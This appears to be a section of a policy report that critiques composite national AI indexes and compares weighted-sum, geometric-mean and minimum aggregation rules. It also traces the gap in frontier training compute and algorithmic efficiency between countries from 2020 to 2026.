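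## Combining the indicators into a ranking

Ranking states by how close they are to frontier capability requires deciding how far plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Britain, for example, has unusually good researchers but long waits for grid connections, while the United Arab Emirates has money and fast construction but few people who have run a large training job. Most published rankings average the indicators. Averaging is reasonable for comparing general AI activity, but it can badly mislead anyone who wants to know which states could train a frontier model.

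### How a composite index works

A composite index combines many indicators into one score. Its compilers choose the indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them and add them up. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a well-documented example. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. The release it describes covers 36 countries and has 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars".

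The tool rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 100:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

In 2023 the United States produced 61 notable models and China 15. If at least one of the other countries produced none, the United States scores 100 and China about 25. China's score shows only that it produced about a quarter as many models as the United States. Readers can't tell from it how many models, or what kind, a frontier state needs.

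The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, followed by a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. They gave some important pillars a low weight because the data were patchy, so the weights partly reflect what is easy to measure. Where a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool fills in the median of all the countries, which could inflate the score of a country that has little to report.

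An indicator's share of the total score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. The table shows some of these shares for the 2024 release.

| Indicator | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Performance of listed supercomputers | 4.6% |
| Whether the government has a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Number of AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Median internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 3.7% |
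| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |
| Gender balance among AI workers | 2.9% |
| Tone of social media posts about AI | 2.2% |

Publishing an AI strategy adds 4.4 points to a country's score, which is more than it would gain from leading the world in notable models and nearly the gap between the fifth and tenth countries in the 2023 ranking. Policy, public opinion, responsible AI, education and diversity together make up 31 per cent of the total.

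The tool has no indicator for electricity or AI chips. Its computing figures come from the Top500 list of supercomputers, which leaves out most of the clusters that AI companies use. Users can change the weights on the tool's website, but they can't add missing indicators that way.

Dividing by population makes the results even less useful for this purpose, as it does with counts of researchers. The tool's per-person ranking puts Luxembourg first with 46.8 points, Singapore second with 43.7 and the United States third with 27.3. Even without this adjustment, Luxembourg ranks third on economic competitiveness, less than a point behind China, because several of the indicators are already rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills.

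### The latest Stanford ranking

The most recent release of the Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses data up to 2024 and, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), a streamlined set of indicators. Stanford HAI planned another update by the end of 2026. According to AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, the new version has 23 indicators in seven pillars. The United States scores 78.6, China 37.0 and India 21.6. The next seven are South Korea, Britain, Singapore, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Canada, with scores from 17.2 down to 15.6. France, where Mistral is based, is outside the top ten.

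Seven countries are less than two points apart, so small changes in method can reorder them. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reports that India climbed from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, while Britain rose from sixth to fifth. But Stanford's earlier release had put Britain third and India fourth in 2023. Stanford presumably recalculated the 2023 ranking with the new indicators, which moved both countries down three places for that year.

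Digital India, an Indian government programme, cites the result as placing the country third in the world for "AI competitiveness and ecosystem vibrancy". India does have a very large number of AI developers and publications, but the ranking is not evidence that India is third in the ability to train a frontier model, because the tool was not designed to measure that.

### Other indexes, other gaps

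Many indexes have even less to do with frontier training. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) surveys nine, including two on readiness to adopt AI, one on responsible AI and one on democratic values. Prabhakar and colleagues score national AI policy by itself and list computing, talent and economic conditions separately, so having more chips doesn't raise a country's policy score.

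Indexes that are meant to measure national strength can give very different results. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports an index from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which covers 46 countries with 41 indicators. The United States scores 78.4, almost the same as in Stanford's tool, but China scores 60.5. China's score is therefore 77 per cent of the American score in the Chinese index, compared with 47 per cent in Stanford's. By comparison, China has acquired about 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022, according to Epoch AI's customs estimates.

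The choice of indicators would be enough to explain the difference between the two indexes, though national bias might account for some of it. The Chinese index includes open-source activity and international cooperation, and China has been gaining on the United States in AI patents per person. The institute itself acknowledges that China is still behind in high-performance computing.

BCG (2026) comes closer to measuring the inputs of frontier training. It has 19 indicators for capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and computing, and it doesn't adjust them for population because competition in supplying AI depends largely on scale. On most indicators, a country that scores 0.5 has half as much as the leading country.

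BCG's computing score is still a poor measure of AI chips. Half of it is the power capacity of all data centres, including those that do no AI work, because BCG found no comparable figures for AI alone. China has 31 gigawatts, about 60 per cent of the United States' 50 or more. But a footnote in the same study cites an analysis that puts American AI computing power at eight times China's, which would give China about 12 per cent. The other half of the score is access to advanced chips, for which even the most tightly restricted countries get 0.5 out of 1.

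BCG averages its indicators except for data, where it multiplies a country's number of mobile-broadband subscriptions by how affordable they are, after rescaling both. A country with many subscribers who can't afford to use much data therefore gets a low score, whereas an average would have given it a middling one. Multiplying makes even more sense for combining chips and engineers.

### Three rules and three invented states

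Suppose an analyst divides each of a state's inputs by the amount that a frontier programme requires, so that 1 means exactly enough. Call the results x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. There are three common ways to combine them:

weighted sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

weighted geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three invented states. Alder has excellent researchers, Birch has plenty of money and electricity, and Cedar has a moderate amount of everything. For brevity, the example uses four equally weighted inputs and leaves out domestic laboratories. The figures are percentages of what frontier AI development requires.

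| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Researchers and engineers | 200 | 5 | 50 |
| Money | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Electricity | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| **Weighted sum** | 85 | **116** | 50 |
| **Weighted geometric mean** | **67** | 59 | 50 |
| **Minimum** | 40 | 5 | **50** |

Each rule puts a different state first. Birch has only a twentieth of the people it needs for a frontier programme, yet it ranks first on the weighted sum, with a score of 116 that wrongly suggests it has more than enough. Under the geometric mean, this shortage puts Birch below Alder. Under the minimum, Birch ranks last and Cedar ranks first, although Cedar is not strong on any indicator.

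The weighted sum is right when one input can fully replace another, as is true of some components of a single input. An analyst can add H100s and B300s after converting them to H100-equivalents, or add the budgets of two ministries, because it doesn't matter which chip supplies the computing power or which ministry supplies the money. The weighted sum also suits a general measure of activity like Stanford's, where nobody claims that a country needs every item.

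The geometric mean lets one input partly make up for another, but a shortage lowers the score more steeply as it gets worse. In the example, halving any one input cuts the score by 16 per cent, whether the state started with plenty of it or very little. This rule fits research output fairly well, since good researchers can get more out of each chip and extra chips let a team run more experiments. But it penalises a shortage of a strictly required input too lightly, unless the state has none of it, in which case the score is zero. It also needs a scale on which zero means none of the input. Stanford's rescaling gives the country with the lowest value a zero even if that value is substantial, and multiplying would then reduce its overall score to zero.

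The minimum suits inputs that a project needs together in fixed amounts. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips but power for only 5,000 can run only 5,000. Most inputs to a large training run work this way in the short term, so the minimum is the best starting point for judging whether a state could carry one out now. It also identifies the binding constraint and has a natural pass mark of 100 per cent. A state that scores below this, as all three invented states do, has too little of at least one input.

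Economists treat all three as cases of a single formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

score = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to 1 gives the weighted sum. As ρ approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. An analyst who is unsure how well the inputs substitute for each other can try several values of ρ and see which states' ranks change. Cedar scores 50 under every rule, so its rank depends only on how much the rule lowers Alder's and Birch's scores for their gaps.

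The minimum has its own weakness, which is that a single bad estimate can decide the result. If Birch has 60 per cent of the researchers it needs but the data missed most of them, its score should be 60 and it should be first. Estimates of AI workforces differ by far more than this error. An assessor using the minimum therefore needs to check the lowest figure much more carefully than the others.

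### How far money can fill the gaps

The minimum also understates what a rich state could do with time. Birch has twice the money it needs and could spend the surplus on engineers. If it raised its researchers from 5 to 70 per cent of the requirement, chips would become its binding constraint at 60 per cent, and it would move from last place to first. A fairer rule for latent capability, the ability to build something within a stated time, is therefore:

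score by a deadline = the smallest, across all inputs, of (what the state has + what it can add by then) ÷ what the frontier will require by then

The inputs a state can add depend on its money and on limits that money can't remove. Electricity is often the easiest input to buy, at least where officials allow gas turbines on site, as they did for Colossus 2. In Germany, a project with similar funding might still have to wait in the queue for a grid connection.

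A state can also hire people and buy whole companies, as in Leicht's plan. New staff would still need time to learn to work together on very large training runs, and the most experienced people may refuse to move. Birch's jump from 5 to 70 per cent in two years would be very ambitious.

Access to chips depends more on American permission than on price. If the United States refuses to license more chips, Birch stays at about 60 per cent however much it offers, unless it can smuggle them, rent them abroad or make its own. A score that averages money and chips obscures this limit, because a state under an American embargo could raise its average by borrowing more money without getting any closer to a frontier model.

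Alder could try the exchange in reverse by raising money on the strength of its researchers, as Moonshot and Z.ai have done. Whether that works depends on what investors expect to earn. The weighted sum counts Alder's surplus of researchers as if it already made up for the missing chips.

### What nuclear indexes got wrong

Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to identify which states could build nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke (2007) collected data on states' latent capability to produce these weapons and used the data, with other variables, to explain which states started weapons programmes and which acquired the weapons. Their index is an equally weighted sum that gives a state one point for each of seven assets: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists, specialists in electronics and explosives, nitric acid production and enough electricity.

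Two other political scientists, Scott Sagan and Jacques Hymans, objected that such counts give high scores to states that could not build a weapon. Most of the assets on the list are signs of an ordinary industrial economy, so a state could collect nearly all the points without being able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and a bomb requires one or the other. Hymans also argued that weapons programmes with ample money and equipment often failed because politicians managed them badly, and a count of engineers or power stations does not measure the quality of management.

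One approach is to measure the indispensable step directly, as Fuhrmann's definitions of nuclear latency do with fissile material production. The AI equivalent would be the size and date of the largest training run that a state's developers have completed.

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, kept the idea of combining many indicators but changed the method. They point out that earlier measures implicitly treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore errors in the data. Their alternative treats a state's nuclear proficiency as a latent variable, something that nobody can observe directly but that makes the observable indicators more or less likely. A standard model of this kind looks like this:

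probability that a state has an item = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d × (p − h)))

Here p is the state's proficiency, h is how hard the item is to acquire, and d is how sharply the item separates proficient states from others. The model estimates all three from which states have which items.

In an invented example, one state has a proficiency of 0 and another has 2. A steel industry has h = −1 and d = 0.5, and an enrichment plant has h = 1 and d = 3. The weaker state then has a 62 per cent chance of having a steel industry, and the stronger state has an 82 per cent chance. For the enrichment plant, the chances are 5 and 95 per cent. An additive index would give one point for each, although a steel industry is only 1.3 times as likely in the stronger state, and so reveals very little about proficiency, while an enrichment plant is 20 times as likely.

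The same lesson applies to AI indicators. Having a national AI strategy should count for almost nothing, because many countries that could never train a frontier model have one, while a completed training run on 100,000 chips should count for a great deal. The method also produces a range of uncertainty for each state, which would discourage people from treating the 0.02-point gap between the United Arab Emirates and Japan in Stanford's latest ranking as meaningful. Epoch AI already uses a similar method for AI models, estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty together.

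Latent-variable models are harder to apply to states' AI capability because only two states are clearly at the frontier. Nuclear researchers have decades of data, including about ten states that acquired weapons and many more that didn't. With only two frontier states, a statistical model could not reliably separate the shared advantages that matter from those that don't. For example, it might give weight to large populations and large armies because the United States and China have both. A latent-variable model improves the weights, but a state that lacks one essential input can still score high if its other indicators are strong. Scoring each state by its lowest indicator avoids this problem.

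The biggest difference is that the nuclear requirements stayed the same, so researchers can compare states across decades on one scale. The requirements for a frontier model rise every year, some faster than others. Suppose Birch's chip requirement grows fivefold a year, as fast as frontier training compute has. If Birch buys no more chips, its stock falls from 60 per cent of the requirement to 12 per cent after one year and 2.4 per cent after two, while the number of engineers it needs may hardly change. An index with fixed thresholds would show no decline in Birch, and one with fixed weights would not reflect the change in what limits it.

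### Separating headquarters from territory

Any of these rules can also misrank a state if the inputs credited to it don't belong to it. In November 2026, the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge published a map of the AI supply chain by Liu and Turobov, which groups 137 elements into 14 layers, from materials such as helium to chip design and data-centre capacity. The map records two kinds of position separately. A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if a firm based there supplies it, wherever production takes place, and a territorial position if production or operations take place within its borders, whoever owns them.

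Switzerland's positions come mostly through its companies, while Vietnam's come mostly from activity on its territory, including chip packaging and testing. Counting both kinds, with any overlap counted once, would give Switzerland nine or ten positions and Vietnam four or five, but these totals would not show what each government can do. Switzerland can regulate the parent companies but has little production to inspect or protect at home. Vietnam can inspect, tax or close the factories, but companies abroad make most of the decisions about investment and technology. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection alone establishes government control.

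Counting a country's positions is a poor way to rank its capability, for the same reason that adding up Jo and Gartzke's seven points is. Their total counts each element once, however important it is, and a total of positions counts each position once, however many firms hold it or how much they produce. ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines would add one position to the Dutch total, as would a small supplier of a widely available product. The map is more useful for finding which inputs a state would have to get from abroad. The United States and China hold several positions in most or all layers, most European countries hold several in fewer layers, and Japan holds a few in many layers.

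Liu and Turobov also compared these positions with 117 policy documents. Four elements accounted for about a third of all references to the supply chain: public subsidies, standards bodies, rules on hosting and data, and national datasets. A third of the 137 elements did not appear in any of the documents. India's policies mention eight elements related to talent, which shows that its government is paying attention to talent but not that India holds eight positions in it. This is further reason to doubt indexes that give points for having a strategy.

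Chip scores also depend on whether chips are counted by location or by domestic ownership. If American cloud companies own half the chips in Birch, its score is 60 per cent by location but only 30 per cent by ownership. The lower figure is closer to what Birch could use if Washington ordered those companies to stop serving it. Birch could use even less if it cannot maintain its own chips without American help.

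## How the line has moved since 2020

In 2021 a company could match the world's largest published training run with about 1,000 chips in roughly a month. OpenAI had set that record in May 2020 with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was about 3.1×10^23 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), and EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* estimates the cost at about $5 million. Within 18 months of GPT-3's release, companies in Israel, South Korea and China had trained models of comparable size. By the end of 2025, the largest known run had used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's, and no developer outside the United States is known to have come close to it.

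### The largest training runs

The table lists the American models that raised the record for training compute.

| Date | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1×10^23 | – |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 8.6×10^23 | 2.7 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5×10^24 | 2.9 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10^25 | 8 |
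| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0×10^25 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 4.6×10^26 | 9 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 5×10^26 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Nearly 10^27 | 2 |

The first three figures follow from the developers' published parameter and token counts, and could be off by a factor of about 1.5. The figures for GPT-4 through Grok 3 come from a list Epoch AI compiled in 2025, but in Epoch AI's later data the figure for Grok 3 is nearer 3.5×10^26. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a *New York Times* analysis that Parekh summarises.

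From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a higher rate of fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. It tracks the five largest models at each date instead of only the record holder. GPT-3 was far ahead of the other large models of its day, so growth measured from GPT-3 looks slower.

The record has risen in jumps. It barely moved for 17 months after GPT-3 or for 14 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Growth may have slowed again since Grok 4. At a fivefold rate, the largest run would have passed 3×10^27 by the autumn of 2026, which is three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. But the leading developers now disclose so little that a larger run could easily have gone unreported.

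The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI was getting better returns from the later, trial-and-error stage of training, but had little time to scale that stage up because of competition. Its total spending on research computing still nearly doubled, to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

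### How close other countries came

The next table compares large models from other countries with the largest American run published by the same date. The figures for 2021 to 2023 again come from the formula and the developers' own counts.

| Date | Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest American run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-α (Huawei) | China | About 5×10^22 | 16% |
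| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | Israel | 3.2×10^23 | About 100% |
| September 2021 | HyperCLOVA (Naver) | South Korea | 1.5×10^23 | 47% |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | China | 2.6×10^23 | 31% |
| June 2022 | YaLM 100B (Yandex) | Russia | 1.8×10^23 | 7% |
| July 2022 | BLOOM (BigScience) | France | 3.9×10^23 | 15% |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | 3.8×10^24 | 18% |
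| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | France | 2.1×10^25 | 42% |
| 2024 | Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | China | 2.5×10^25 | 50% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3.4×10^24 | 7% |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | France | About 8×10^24 | 2% |

Several states were near the frontier in 2021. Jurassic-1 was as large a training run as GPT-3, and HyperCLOVA was about half as large. Yuan 1.0 was 84 per cent as large as the record run that stood until Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing in the same month. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, used about 5×10^23 FLOP, so Britain also belongs in this group if DeepMind counts as British.

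Parameter counts made some of these projects look larger than they were. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. But it was a mixture-of-experts model, like A.X K1, and the academy published too little about its training to support a compute estimate. Naver announced a HyperCLOVA with 204 billion parameters, but its technical paper documents one with 82 billion, the version in the table.

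By the summer of 2022, new models from Russia and France were down to 7 and 15 per cent of the training compute of the largest publicly known model. Even those shares overstate how close the two countries were. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and France's BLOOM used less than 2 per cent as much compute. Part of the apparent closeness in 2021 and 2022 probably came from leading developers working on larger, unreleased models.

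France and China recovered to an estimated 40 to 50 per cent of the largest training run in 2024, although Epoch AI's estimate for France's Mistral Large 2 is rough because it relies partly on test scores. In February 2025, Grok 3 raised the record ninefold. This reduced DeepSeek-V3, released two months earlier, from 7 per cent of the largest run to about 1 per cent.

Both times, other countries caught up while the record was unchanged and fell behind again when it rose sharply. Those increases are now much harder to match. BigScience, an international group of volunteer researchers, trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia A100s in a French public supercomputer over about four months. A research ministry could fund a run of that size from its ordinary budget, but a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 61,000 of the faster H100s for nine months.

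### Measuring the gap in years

A share of 2 per cent sounds hopeless, but in a field that grows fivefold a year it puts a state less than three years behind. The conversion is:

gap in years = log(frontier compute ÷ state's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth of frontier compute)

For South Korea at the end of 2025, the ratio between Grok 4 and A.X K1 is 250, so the gap is log(250) ÷ log(5) = 2.40 ÷ 0.70, or 3.4 years. The table gives the same calculation for two states at two dates.

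| State and date | State's model | Frontier model | Ratio | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, September 2021 | HyperCLOVA | GPT-3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| South Korea, end of 2025 | A.X K1 | Grok 4 | 250 | 3.4 |
| France, July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France, December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Grok 4 | About 60 | 2.6 |

Using France's largest run so far, Mistral Large 2, for the last row would give a gap of 2.0 years. Changing the growth rate to four or six, the ends of Epoch AI's interval, would put South Korea's gap at 4.0 or 3.1 years. The formula also assumes steady growth, while the frontier moved in jumps. The frontier passed A.X K1's level with PaLM in April 2022, more than three and a half years before the end of 2025, which is close to the formula's estimate. But it passed HyperCLOVA's level with GPT-3, 16 months before Naver's paper, and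 the formula gives a gap of only six months.

These figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the state's current level. The time the state needs to reach today's frontier depends on its own growth rate. In January 2025, Epoch AI compared language models from inside and outside China, using the ten largest in each group at each date. The training compute of the Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold elsewhere. At its own growth rate, China needed two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached, which implies a gap of about eightfold in compute. At the growth rate outside China, the same gap is only 1.4 years.

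If both trends continued, the ratio between them would grow by about two-thirds each year. The Chinese rate is uncertain, because an equally defensible fit gives 3.5-fold growth and a catch-up time of 18 months. The data may also cover Chinese models less well, although Epoch AI made a particular effort to find them.

### Shares of training compute by year

Another way to follow the line is to add up the compute of all large models released in a year and break the total down by country. Poleg does this in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of the compute. The approximate shares below come from summing the models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's 2025 list by year of release.

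| Year | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2024 | 64% | 23% | 14% |
| 2025, to the middle of the year | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The rest of the world's share in 2024 consists of two Mistral models and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Without Grok 3, the American share in 2025 would still be 97 per cent, so that model alone doesn't explain the collapse. The collapse does depend on the cut-off, because a threshold of 10^25 FLOP excludes all of DeepSeek's models. The list was also compiled before Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, so China's share for the whole of 2025 was probably higher.

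The list gives no compute figure for many American models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they add nothing to the American total. It is also unclear whether to count DeepMind, which works on Gemini, as British or American. Poleg splits a model equally among the countries its developers come from, and splitting Gemini 1.0 Ultra between Britain and the United States would give Britain about a quarter of the total for 2023.

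China's 23 per cent in 2024 may be too high. Half of it comes from a single model, Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, whose compute Epoch AI inferred from its test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It overestimated the compute of all three individual Chinese models in the published check, and put DeepSeek-V2's at 4.6 times the true figure. An efficient developer, or one that trained on a stronger model's answers, will look as if it used more compute than it did.

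For earlier years, Epoch AI's count of models above 10^23 FLOP is more useful than a sum of their compute. Epoch AI counts no Chinese models above that threshold in mid-2020, two by the end of 2021 and three by February 2022. China has since come to account for about a quarter of all such models, but its gains at this level are weak evidence of its position at the frontier, which is now several thousand times higher.

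### The cost of matching an older model

While the compute used at the frontier rises, the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls, because developers find better training methods and better data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the rate of this fall from more than 200 results, dated 2012 to 2023, on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months), which is about a 2.8-fold fall each year.

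Most newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of open models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a median of 16-fold and a forecast of about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's February 2026 review gives an estimate of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every three and a half months.

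The table starts from GPT-4 and shows what constant rates would imply.

| Years after GPT-4's release | Largest run, growing fivefold a year | GPT-4's level, falling 2.8-fold a year | GPT-4's level, falling tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 |
| 1 | 1.1×10^26 | 7×10^24 | 2×10^24 |
| 2 | 5×10^26 | 2.6×10^24 | 2×10^23 |
| 3 | 2.6×10^27 | 9×10^23 | 2×10^22 |

At 35 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take almost two years to repeat GPT-4's training run. If the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level falls at the slower of the two rates, the same chips could reach that level in about a month by March 2026, and a university consortium could carry out such a run. The largest training run would by then use nearly 3,000 times as much compute as that month-long run.

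The faster, tenfold rate would cut the month to 17 hours, which is hard to believe. That much compute would train a model with 3.5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and a model that small is unlikely to hold as much knowledge as GPT-4. The tenfold rate is a guess about recent progress, including progress in the later stages of training, and nobody claims that it held steady for three years.

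The requirement also falls faster for some abilities than for others. DeepSeek trained small Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. Epoch AI reports that the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 per cent on a test of school and competition mathematics, against R1's 97. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 34 per cent, against R1's 72. A state could therefore come close to a frontier model cheaply in one subject and remain far behind in another.

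Estimates of the overall rate are weak. Few developers publish their training compute, and tests become too easy within a few years, so some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. One such line implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. The more elaborate statistical studies usually assume, wrongly, that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI cites a critic who calculated that this assumption could make a published growth rate up to nine times too high.

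DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and came out 21 months later, which works out at 2.8-fold a year, the same as the 2024 estimate. But SemiAnalysis found that it also matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a combined set of tests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and it came out only seven months earlier, which works out at more than 60-fold a year. The second rate relies on an uncertain compute figure and a very short interval, while the first doesn't account for DeepSeek-V3 being better than the original GPT-4, so the true rate is probably in between.

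### Why the lag in ability is shorter than the lag in compute

Researchers multiply a developer's training compute by the efficiency of its methods to get its effective compute, which is the compute an older method would have needed for the same result. If frontier compute grows fivefold and efficiency grows tenfold in a year, effective compute grows 50-fold that year.

If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a state with a tenth of the frontier's compute is log(10) ÷ log(5), or 1.4 years, behind on compute alone. If its developers' methods are as good as the leaders', the gap in effective compute is still tenfold, but the lag is shorter because effective compute grows faster than compute alone. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold, and the lag is log(10) ÷ log(50), or about seven months. With efficiency growing only 2.8-fold a year, the lag is ten months.

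The estimated lag of seven months matches the average by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023. The inputs are too uncertain for this match to carry much weight, but the calculation does explain how a country can have far less compute and be only slightly behind. The lag also depends heavily on keeping up with methods. If the same state used methods that were a year old, its effective compute would be a hundredth of the frontier's and its lag would double to 14 months.

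### DeepSeek and the case for efficiency

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some reasoning tests only months after o1 came out. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and speculatively guesses 4×10^25 for o1. Many people concluded that clever methods could make up for a shortage of chips, and that countries that had stopped competing at the frontier could do so again.

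A shortage of computing power gave DeepSeek a reason to try risky ideas that reduced how much it needed, while a leader with a much larger training run has more to lose if an untested method fails. Good ideas also spread quickly once others know that they work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

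But leaders can copy followers' methods too, and DeepSeek had published its own. Epoch AI also points out that companies with a lot of compute developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models and large language models built on the Transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use.

Some methods help the leading developers more than the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. In its experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. A developer with the larger amount of compute would therefore have 30 times as much effective compute as one with the smaller amount if both used LSTMs, but about 120 times as much if both used Transformers.

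The same study attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The first was the move to the Transformer, and the second was the discovery, associated with DeepMind's Chinchilla model, that developers had been training overly large models on too little data. If so, much of the measured progress came from applying these two ideas to ever larger runs, and a state whose runs stopped growing would miss most of it.

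The evidence for the 88 per cent figure is limited. The study's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolates the results to 10^23, a 100,000-fold increase. It also leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains. Better data also helps small developers, particularly if they can get it from a stronger model.

DeepSeek's timing was also unusually good. The largest published training run had not grown for more than a year, and reasoning was a new technique that gave large gains before anyone had spent much compute on it. A follower with a strong team could therefore catch up in that area almost at once. R1 is good evidence that such opportunities occur and that DeepSeek could use one, but much weaker evidence that a state without thousands of chips and an experienced laboratory could do the same.

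### After 2026

The argument that the line will tighten rests mainly on the growth of data centres. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the present record. Epoch AI also thinks the American lead is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because Chinese developers are short of chips, and it quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the lead may be widening. Leaders can also use their best models to speed up their research before anyone else has access to them.

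However, growth in computing power may slow. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects overall growth to slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't add chips faster. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's AI computing capacity will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, because chipmakers can't get enough lithography machines. It expects the United States to have just under 70 per cent of the total by then, China 15, Europe about 5 and everyone else 11. These are shares of electrical capacity, which overstate China's share of computing power because its chips use more electricity for the same work.

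Slower growth in frontier compute would make the gap in years a misleading measure. A state with a tenth of the frontier's compute is 1.4 years behind if the frontier grows fivefold a year, and more than ten years behind if it grows 1.25-fold. But the state would find it easier to catch up in the second case, because whatever it built would stay useful for longer.

Surprising evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic published figures on its models' capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that most of Anthropic's frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including the later stages, and that many took considerably less. Another user replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026 but does not rule out that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, used more.

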